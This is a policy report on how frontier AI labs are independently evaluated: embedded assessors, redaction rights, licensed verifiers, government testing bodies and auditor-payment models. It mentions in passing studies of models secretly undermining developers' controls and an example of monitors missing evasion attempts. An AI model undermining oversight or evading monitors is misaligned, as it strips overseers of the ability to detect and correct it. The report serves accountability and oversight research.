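Anthropic's terms are more generous on scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's team has company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, which Anthropic compares to the arrangement for resident bank examiners. Bank examiners, however, have legal authority, while Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

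METR's team is also small. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the assessment METR published in November. They held about 15 interviews and used internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but it said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. More staff might have narrowed that range a little, though much of the uncertainty came from evidence that could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

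OpenAI divided the work by subject. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly undermine their developers' controls. METR is examining misaligned behaviour (conduct that goes against the developers' intentions) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is using its tools to monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

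Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what employees worry about. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news about a manager might reasonably decide not to write.

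OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A narrow pilot is a sensible way to find practical problems. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

### Who controls the report

Both labs can remove evidence from a report, but the evaluator can tell readers when they do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission a "meta-transparency" right. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, though unfavourable findings will often also contain confidential information.

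Anthropic can redact only material in categories fixed in advance, but it also decides what belongs in them, which weakens the limit considerably. A category such as "information that could help competitors" could cover almost any detail of how a lab trains its models. An outside arbiter with the right security clearance would be a better judge of disputed redactions and would rarely need to publish anything.

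Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also lets the company being examined block employee statements that Apollo can't verify on its own.

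The restriction on what Transluce can publish about unreleased models probably hurts readers the most. Transluce will get privileged access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but the public will learn only about models that are already on the market.

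However, Transluce will publish what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused. Every shared body should do the same, because readers can draw their own conclusions from a refusal, and a lab that knows this has a reason to grant more access.

The agreements also cover evaluators' careers in outline. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab needs to keep spies out, but it could also use this veto to exclude a known critic. Publishing the number of rejected candidates and the general reasons would make misuse harder.

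### A review that agreed and still criticised

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows what an evaluator can tell the public without deep access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It reasoned that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

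Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the report for METR, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. But they based this conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

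If METR is right, the July verdict depends on the model's limited capabilities rather than on safeguards that would also work against a more capable model. The verdict so provides little evidence about the next model, and someone who reads only the verdict will miss that limit. METR's later estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving makes the limit more pressing. A shared body should therefore state what each verdict depends on and when it expires.

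METR had read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful outsider who had read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about it.

This could happen without any dishonesty by Anthropic. Suppose a lab tests a monitor with 50 attempts to evade it, and the monitor catches 40. The lab publishes all 40 catches and two of the misses, but withholds the other eight misses because they would teach attackers how to evade the monitor. Readers see a catch rate of 40 out of 42, or 95%, when the true rate is 80%. Each omission is reasonable, but together they make the monitor look better than it is, because misses are more dangerous to publish than catches.

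An evaluator can correct much of this without revealing secrets, by publishing the overall rate or saying which way the missing evidence points. METR did the latter, which is strong evidence that an evaluator can help readers even when they can't see what it saw. Yet Jurkovic and colleagues couldn't correct for anything Anthropic had also left out of its internal report. Anthropic's feedback before publication led to minor rewording and clarification, and some improvements to method, but didn't change the conclusions.

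More access can make an evaluator's verdict more or less favorable. In May, METR indicated that it would probably have disagreed with part of an earlier Anthropic risk report if it had relied only on the evidence in that report.

Cotra doubts that expert verdicts of this kind are enough. If evaluators rely on judgement that nobody else can inspect, other researchers can't find their mistakes or turn good practice into a standard. Cotra would rather labs published more of the evidence about risk. That seems right for test methods and aggregate results, but it won't work for instructions for defeating a monitor. Someone will have to review that kind of evidence on the public's behalf.

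### Licensed verifiers

Several American states want to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly the idea has spread through legislatures.

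- California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply to a state agency for IVO status if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. It doesn't make any AI company use one.
- Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five IVOs. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.
- Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit for catastrophic risks from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies.
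- In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

Connecticut's reward gives companies a reason to seek verification, but also to seek the most lenient verifier available. A verifier protected from lawsuits would risk less by being lenient. Lawsuits are one of the few ways an injured outsider could punish a negligent evaluator, so Congress should be wary of granting that protection.

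Kalkar and colleagues propose strengthening verifiers in ways that the labs' current agreements don't. The verifier would record its questions, methods and evidence needs before testing, and explain any later change. An arbitration authority would make binding decisions in disputes over access. If a lab withheld essential information, the verifier could publish a finding of insufficient evidence, so the lab couldn't improve its result by withholding it. A separate body would license the verifiers and see their full reports.

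They also object that most of the new laws concentrate on frontier labs and catastrophic risks. A hospital needs to know how a model behaves with its own patients and software, which a general approval of the model won't show. Evaluation results would therefore apply only to a particular version of a model in a particular use. Two of the four authors work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company, and all four belong to an evaluation foundation, so they may have an interest in a larger market for evaluations.

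### Safeguards and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels to show how strong an audit is. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, auditors rely less on the company's statements, see more non-public information and look at risks across the whole company. The paper calls for the leading labs to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

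On this scale, METR's access to Anthropic is probably moving towards level 2, while six weeks of access to selected OpenAI documents is closer to level 1. Labels like these would help customers who know only that both labs have outside assessors. Customers would also learn from them that neither kind of audit can rule out deception by a determined lab.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships with labs, and that people moving between labs and auditors wait out a cooling-off period. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, which would stop labs from shopping around for favourable auditors, and urgent research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess.

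A cooling-off period would reduce researchers' hope of a quick job offer from a lab, but if they must wait a year between jobs without pay, some will never work for an evaluator. The evaluator would need to pay them during the wait or limit the rule to labs they had personally assessed. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of whom know the problems well and might benefit from a larger auditing industry.

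### One evaluator or several

A lab that can choose among evaluators may pick the most lenient. Shopping can damage credibility even if every evaluator is strict and honest, because a lab can keep trying until one makes a mistake. Take the strict body from the earlier example, which passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, and assume again that 80% of models are safe. If a lab can try five such evaluators and publish only a pass, an unsafe model has a

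1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

chance of getting through. With the same five evaluators available, a rule that two of them must examine every model and both must pass it would have the opposite effect.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model is safe after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One strict evaluator | 10% | 97% |
| Lab tries up to five and publishes only a pass | 41% | 91% |
| Two evaluators must both pass the model | 1% | 99.7% |
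| Two must both pass it, but they make identical mistakes | 10% | 97% |

The two-evaluator rule would also wrongly hold up nearly one safe model in ten, which labs could reasonably object to. The middle rows assume that evaluators err independently, but evaluators often use similar methods and belong to the same social circles. Kalkar and colleagues cite research warning that this may create a "monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same risks. Adding one evaluator with a different background may therefore help more than adding three with the same background as the first.

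With a single evaluator, labs couldn't shop around for a lenient one. The evaluator could also bargain harder for access, since a lab couldn't threaten to take its business elsewhere. But no outsider could tell if the evaluator became lazy or captured, because only it and the lab would see the confidential evidence.

OpenAI's arrangement has four assessors but gets only part of the benefit of having several, because each mostly covers its own subject. Apollo Research and METR may both learn something about how training affects misbehaviour, but on most questions there is only one outside opinion. METR also works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a weakness in its methods could affect the public's view of two leading labs.

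Shopping for a favorable evaluator looks easier to prevent than the problems of a monopoly. Labs would have to announce each assessment before it starts, and evaluators would have to publish either a result or a reason for stopping. Outsiders could then see when an assessment was abandoned, whereas in METR's joint assessment of four labs, a company could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. A second evaluator could also re-examine a random sample of verdicts using the original evidence, which would catch some of the errors that go unnoticed when there is only one evaluator.

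If only one nonprofit insisted on such rules, labs might give access to a less strict rival instead, so evaluators would do better to adopt them together. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, already publishes AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce has promised to use it when reporting the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A lab could still choose an evaluator outside the group, but it would have to explain to its customers why.

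## A government agency as evaluator

A lab that dislikes an independent evaluator's terms can go to another evaluator or do without one. Only a government can take that choice away, by legally requiring labs to give evaluators access. Neither the American nor the British government has done this, and both of their testing bodies still rely on the labs' cooperation. The American body also shows how quickly a government can weaken its own evaluator.

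### What only a state can supply

The US road-safety agency can test cars without carmakers' permission. It buys them from dealers, crashes them into walls and publishes the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with AI testing. An AI agency could likewise pay to use a model that is already on sale, but it would need the lab's consent or a law to test a model before release or to read the lab's training records.

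Governments also have information that labs don't. To judge whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator needs to know at which steps most attackers fail, and weapons scientists and intelligence agencies know more about that than labs do. CEPA, a Washington think tank, counts this kind of information among the main strengths of government institutes. Private evaluators can hire people with security clearances, but the government decides who gets one. However, results from tests based on secret information are hard to publish.

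Taxpayers fund a government agency, so a lab can't punish it by withholding a fee. Politicians can still cut its budget, and they may have their own reasons to dislike a finding.

### Which tests to keep in public hands

Stein and colleagues compared nine industries to find out when governments do the checking themselves. They covered aircraft, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They scored each industry on factors such as how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risks were, how expensive it was to verify a company's claims and how secret the information was.

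Governments did more of the work where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, officials help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

Stein and colleagues would give public bodies a direct part in the most safety-critical tests and leave the rest to supervised private auditors, because frontier AI has few developers and its worst risks look more like those of aviation than those of radios. In one such test, biologists and engineers might try to get weapons advice from a model with its safeguards removed. Government-appointed outside experts could also do this work.

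The number of staff an agency would need for this varies widely depending on which industry is used as a model. Stein and colleagues scaled the number of public employees in each industry to the size of the American AI industry, whose 2024 revenue they put at $25 billion.

| Audit | Public staff | Staff if scaled to AI | Access to companies' information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
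| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | When officials suspect a problem |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | When officials suspect a problem |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | Limited |

This method is crude, as Stein and colleagues admit. It scales forty nuclear specialists up to more than a thousand only because their field is so small. Their assumption that examining a single threat can take up to a dozen auditors may be more useful. Five threats would then need up to 60 people, who would cost up to $18 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each, excluding computing power.

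The comparison describes who does the checking in each industry but doesn't measure how well the checking works. Aviation is a warning, because the US aviation agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Stein and colleagues also treat public bodies as independent largely because the public scrutinises them, which assumes that the public can see what those bodies find.

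### CAISSI: three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the Commerce Department's standards institute. Leading labs agreed to share details of their models with it, but it could not require them to. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus from "safety" to "innovation", according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. On 29 September 2026 the president ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

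The change of mission could matter more than the new name, which does little harm by itself. Staff whose job is to help an industry innovate may hesitate to publish a result that delays one of its products.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but Burns was gone after four days. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, relays a *Washington Post* report that the White House forced Burns out after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an account closer to the department's, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department decided to appoint Chris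 Fall instead.

A recent lab employee running the body that tests the lab is a reasonable concern, but a published waiting period for former employees of every lab would have dealt with it. Removing one person after four days, during a political dispute with that person's former employer, gives everyone else at the centre a reason to avoid offending the White House.

Fall resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs the standards institute, would also serve as the centre's acting director. In November the centre still had no permanent head. It gets $10 million a year, little more than half the cost of the 60 auditors in the example above. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

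### The end of public reports

In May 2026, Transformer reports, the Commerce Department deleted without explanation part of a web page describing the centre's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A short pause might have made sense while the government introduced classified tests and decided what it could safely publish, but in November ABC News was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

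Members of both parties objected. In a letter published on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that more of its research would help companies that develop models and tests (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why the centre no longer published information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

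The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' press release about that letter, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), says this information was missing from the centre's latest work. That suggests the centre was still publishing something about Chinese models. If so, the omission is harder to defend than a complete pause in publication, because somebody had to decide which findings to leave out.

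Officials do less damage by hiding failures than by changing them to passes. The strict body in the earlier example tests 1,000 models and passes 760 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones. If officials publish every pass and hide every failure, a model with a published pass is still 97% likely to be safe. Readers who know which models the agency tested can also infer which ones failed. If officials instead turn half of the failures into passes, 110 unsafe models will have a pass, and the likelihood that a passed model is safe drops to 88%.

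There is no public evidence that anyone has changed CAISI's findings, although ABC News reports that critics fear it. The deleted web page matters because readers who don't know which labs have agreed to testing can't interpret the centre's silence. A government evaluator should at least publicly list each model it has tested once that model is on the market.

### Closer to the president

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's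 leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

The move could make the centre more influential. Transformer complains that America's system for vetting AI models has little effect on what happens to them. If testers found that a model could help an attacker shut down a power grid, a science adviser with access to the president could do more about it than the acting head of a small unit at Commerce. ABC News reports that some people expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Even doubling its budget would cost the government very little.

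However, the centre would answer to people who want American AI companies to succeed and who would share the blame for a bad result. The move might therefore make its findings more useful to the president but less believable to everyone else. Private briefings would be fine if the centre also had to publish a summary on a fixed date, whether or not the White House approved of it.

### Britain's institute

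Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a ministry that also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. On the day of the name change, the ministry announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The ministry therefore has much the same conflict of interest as the US Commerce Department.

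ABC News puts CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies that the institute's budget is roughly $80 million. In 2025 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff. It had recruited some of them from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, which CEPA thinks helped it win companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, credits early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff.

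CEPA reports that the institute has tested more than 30 frontier models and found major safety gaps in every leading one. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States with access. Within a week it publicly warned that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. The institute also shares its testing methods through its open-source software, Inspect, so other researchers can run similar tests. CEPA's article is by a writer on a fellowship funded by Google, one of the companies the institute tests, but anyone can read the published evaluations.

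The institute can't compel labs to cooperate or stop them from launching a model. In April 2024, about six months after leading labs agreed to government testing, Politico reported that most of them still hadn't given the institute access to models before release. It now has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs get free help from experts who have access to secret information, and a bad result doesn't block a launch. If the institute gained the power to block launches, some labs might refuse to take part unless Parliament also made access compulsory.

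CAISI and the British institute began in the same year, both without legal powers and both inside ministries that promote business. The British institute has published far more, probably because ministers gave it steady support and let it speak publicly. But they created it without an act of Parliament, so a future minister could easily cut its budget or stop its reports.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

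American reformers used to have a standard way to protect agencies from political interference. Congress would put an agency under a board whose members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for serious failings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) worked this way, and the Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any such failing. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 case. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, that officials who use that power act for the president, and that the president can't answer for them without being able to remove them. It treated the FTC's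 powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies and take them to court as executive power.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of other boards at will. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, keep their protection from being fired without cause because of the Fed's distinct history. An AI agency couldn't claim a similar history. The three dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should get this exception.

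CAISSI's director never had this protection, so the ruling didn't change that job, but it matters for plans to replace CAISSI with something more independent. The majority did not decide whether the ruling covers offices that hold no executive power, and it cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that tested models with the labs' permission and published the results might therefore still have directors whom the president couldn't fire at will. That protection would almost certainly not be available if the body could fine a lab or block a launch.

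Compulsory access falls in between. Congress has long demanded documents for its own investigations, but punishing a lab that refused access would look like enforcing the law. Congress could let a protected body do the testing and leave enforcement to an ordinary agency. The president could then weaken the tests by telling that agency to do nothing, though the testers could still say publicly that a lab had refused.

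The ruling may also affect staff below the board. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the opinion made no exception for the rules that protect ordinary civil servants, although other precedents do protect them. Scientists would be less willing to publish unwelcome test results if they could lose their jobs over them.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also restrain an agency by requiring a quorum before its board acts, or a majority so large that members of both parties must agree. Either rule could seriously delay an evaluation that has to finish before a launch. A legal deadline for publication seems better suited. Congress could probably require the agency to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days, because the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. The president could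 still fire the director, but the deadline would apply to any successor.

### Political control: accountability or corruption

The majority in Slaughter defended presidential control as a form of accountability. It said that when officials use power badly, voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire." It also argued that agencies protected from the president tend to become more obedient to Congress.

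This argument has some force for AI. Someone has to decide how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable in exchange for a model that helps doctors and engineers, and no test can settle that. Unlike METR's board, a president who gets it wrong can be voted out. An elected government can also weigh dangers outside an evaluator's expertise, such as falling behind a foreign military.

But voters can only punish what they know about. A president who suppresses a report also hides the evidence that it should have been published, and the damage may appear years later, after that president has left office. Governments also buy AI models for their armies, compete with other countries and quarrel with particular companies, so politics could make a report too harsh as well as too lenient. If CAISI published a damning report on an Anthropic model, many readers would wonder whether it reflected the model's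 flaws or the White House's dispute with the company.

Political control is much easier to defend for decisions than for measurements. Elected officials should decide how to respond to a model that gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, but whether the model does so is a factual question whose answer doesn't depend on who is in office.

Britain already separates economic forecasting from policymaking. Until 2010 the finance ministry produced its own forecasts, which the finance minister could adjust to make a budget look affordable. The independent Office for Budget Responsibility now produces them. The minister still decides on taxes and spending, but can't appoint or dismiss the office's leaders without the consent of a parliamentary committee. An ordinary act of Parliament could give the AI Security Institute the same protection.

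### Public money at arm's length

The nearest American equivalent is a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), which a government agency pays for and a university or other outside organisation runs. For example, the California Institute of Technology manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes such a centre for the Commerce Department.

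Pay is one of the main reasons to use an outside contractor, which could offer higher salaries than the civil service and hire faster. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. A contractor's staff could also publish basic research, which many people in industry can't. A prototype with a few dozen researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full-sized centre, the proposal cites an existing software engineering centre with about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million.

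The contractor's employees wouldn't be government officials, so the president couldn't simply fire them. Regulations also require these centres to work in the public interest and to be free from organisational conflicts of interest. A university that took large gifts from an AI lab might have trouble meeting that condition.

The government would still have plenty of control. It would choose the contractor, approve its projects and sign an agreement lasting at most five years. NASA sets broad goals and leaves much of the detail to its laboratory, but the laboratory still depends on government funding. In 2024 it laid off about 530 people because of doubts about funding for a mission to bring back samples from Mars. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions complaints that the Department of Energy came to micromanage its centres.

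The proposal has two weaknesses of its own. First, the same laboratory would evaluate AI models, identify their security risks and help promote American AI exports. A buyer in Brazil would have good reason to doubt a laboratory that both tested a model and promoted it. Second, regulations require the sponsor to have enough expertise to judge the centre's work, a task the proposal gives to CAISI. With $10 million and no permanent director, CAISI may not be able to do that well.

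New centres are also slow to set up. Recent ones have taken about 18 months from the first announcement, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear. The government could start sooner by giving the work to an existing centre, though according to the proposal, none now specialises in evaluating frontier models.

Congress could also create its own AI evaluator, modelled on the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The president can't dismiss that office's head, who serves a 15-year term. The new evaluator could test models and report its findings, but it couldn't punish a lab, because the Supreme Court doesn't let officials who answer to Congress enforce the law. It would suit committees that want technical advice before they legislate, but it would need labs' consent or a subpoena to see unreleased models.

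For routine tests of dangerous abilities, a contractor-run centre looks more practical, as long as Congress guarantees it in law multi-year funding and the right to publish unclassified findings without the sponsoring department's approval. Otherwise, the officials who paused CAISSI's reports could use the contractor's funding agreement to pause its reports too.

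## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Officials who control a testing centre's funding can silence it without firing anyone. A lab that hires its own auditor has at least as much power, because it supplies the money, picks the assessor and negotiates the fee. Most industries use this company-pays model, but the company doesn't have to do all three. Kalkar and colleagues point out, for example, that when Britain's financial regulator wants an outside expert to review a bank, the bank pays but the regulator can choose the expert.

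A company that chooses its own assessors can keep hiring lenient ones. The fee matters too, because too little money prevents an assessor from doing the work properly, while a great deal makes the assessor depend on the client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset such a valuable client.

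### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on separating these decisions comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and report the results to the regulator. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently not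 taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
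- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning the plants and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

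Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors must therefore have passed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, or 88%. The hypothetical captured body in the first section of this report passed only 70% of unsafe models. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, where a reading is legal but not suspiciously low, when only 19% were actually in that range.

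Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut that to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement came from the new incentives and not just from better firms signing up.

Plants then polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, a modest difference compared with the usual spread of readings. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points,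 which could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because the regulator rarely took severe action against small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

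### From 473 plants to a handful of labs

Frontier AI has perhaps six important labs and not many more evaluators able to assess them. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but they say American experience shows that concern for reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

Random assignment works less well in a small market if labs can object to the result. Suppose four evaluators are available and one is lenient. A lottery gives a lab a 25% chance of getting the lenient one. If the lab can first reject one evaluator without giving a reason, its chance rises to 33%. With two rejections the chance is 50%, and with three the lab can choose its evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge an assignment only over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, which is about as broad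 as a right to object can safely be.

Annual lotteries would also waste effort, because an evaluator needs months to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books. For a lab, three years might be a suitable term before a new draw. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between labs, but rotation does little if the lab picks the replacement. Gujarat's auditors were passing most offenders even though the state already had a three-year limit.

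Re-checks are the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. AI evaluators can rerun an automated test on the same version of a model, but much of their work is judgement, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A bonus for matching a second evaluator's results would push everyone towards the same methods and blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues would instead pay evaluators for completing agreed stages and following a plan approved in advance, with no extra money for finding more failures. A re-check could then test whether the evaluator followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

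The effect on emissions may not carry over to AI labs at all. Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study, so plants had reason to fear an honest report. No American agency routinely imposes comparable penalties on AI labs. Honest AI evaluations would still inform customers and the public, but the labs might not respond by making their models safer.

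### Ratings that issuers paid for

The credit-rating industry shows how a market with very few assessors can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate the securities. Three agencies with valuable reputations dominated the business. Kalkar and colleagues write that a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

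The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall, so those downgrades don't prove that the fees corrupted the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that give more direct evidence about the cause. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency. The surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

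Even with good technical staff, an evaluator that depends on a lab for future work might soften its published verdict. Charging readers instead of labs would remove that pressure, but it is hard to charge for a safety verdict that everyone needs to see.

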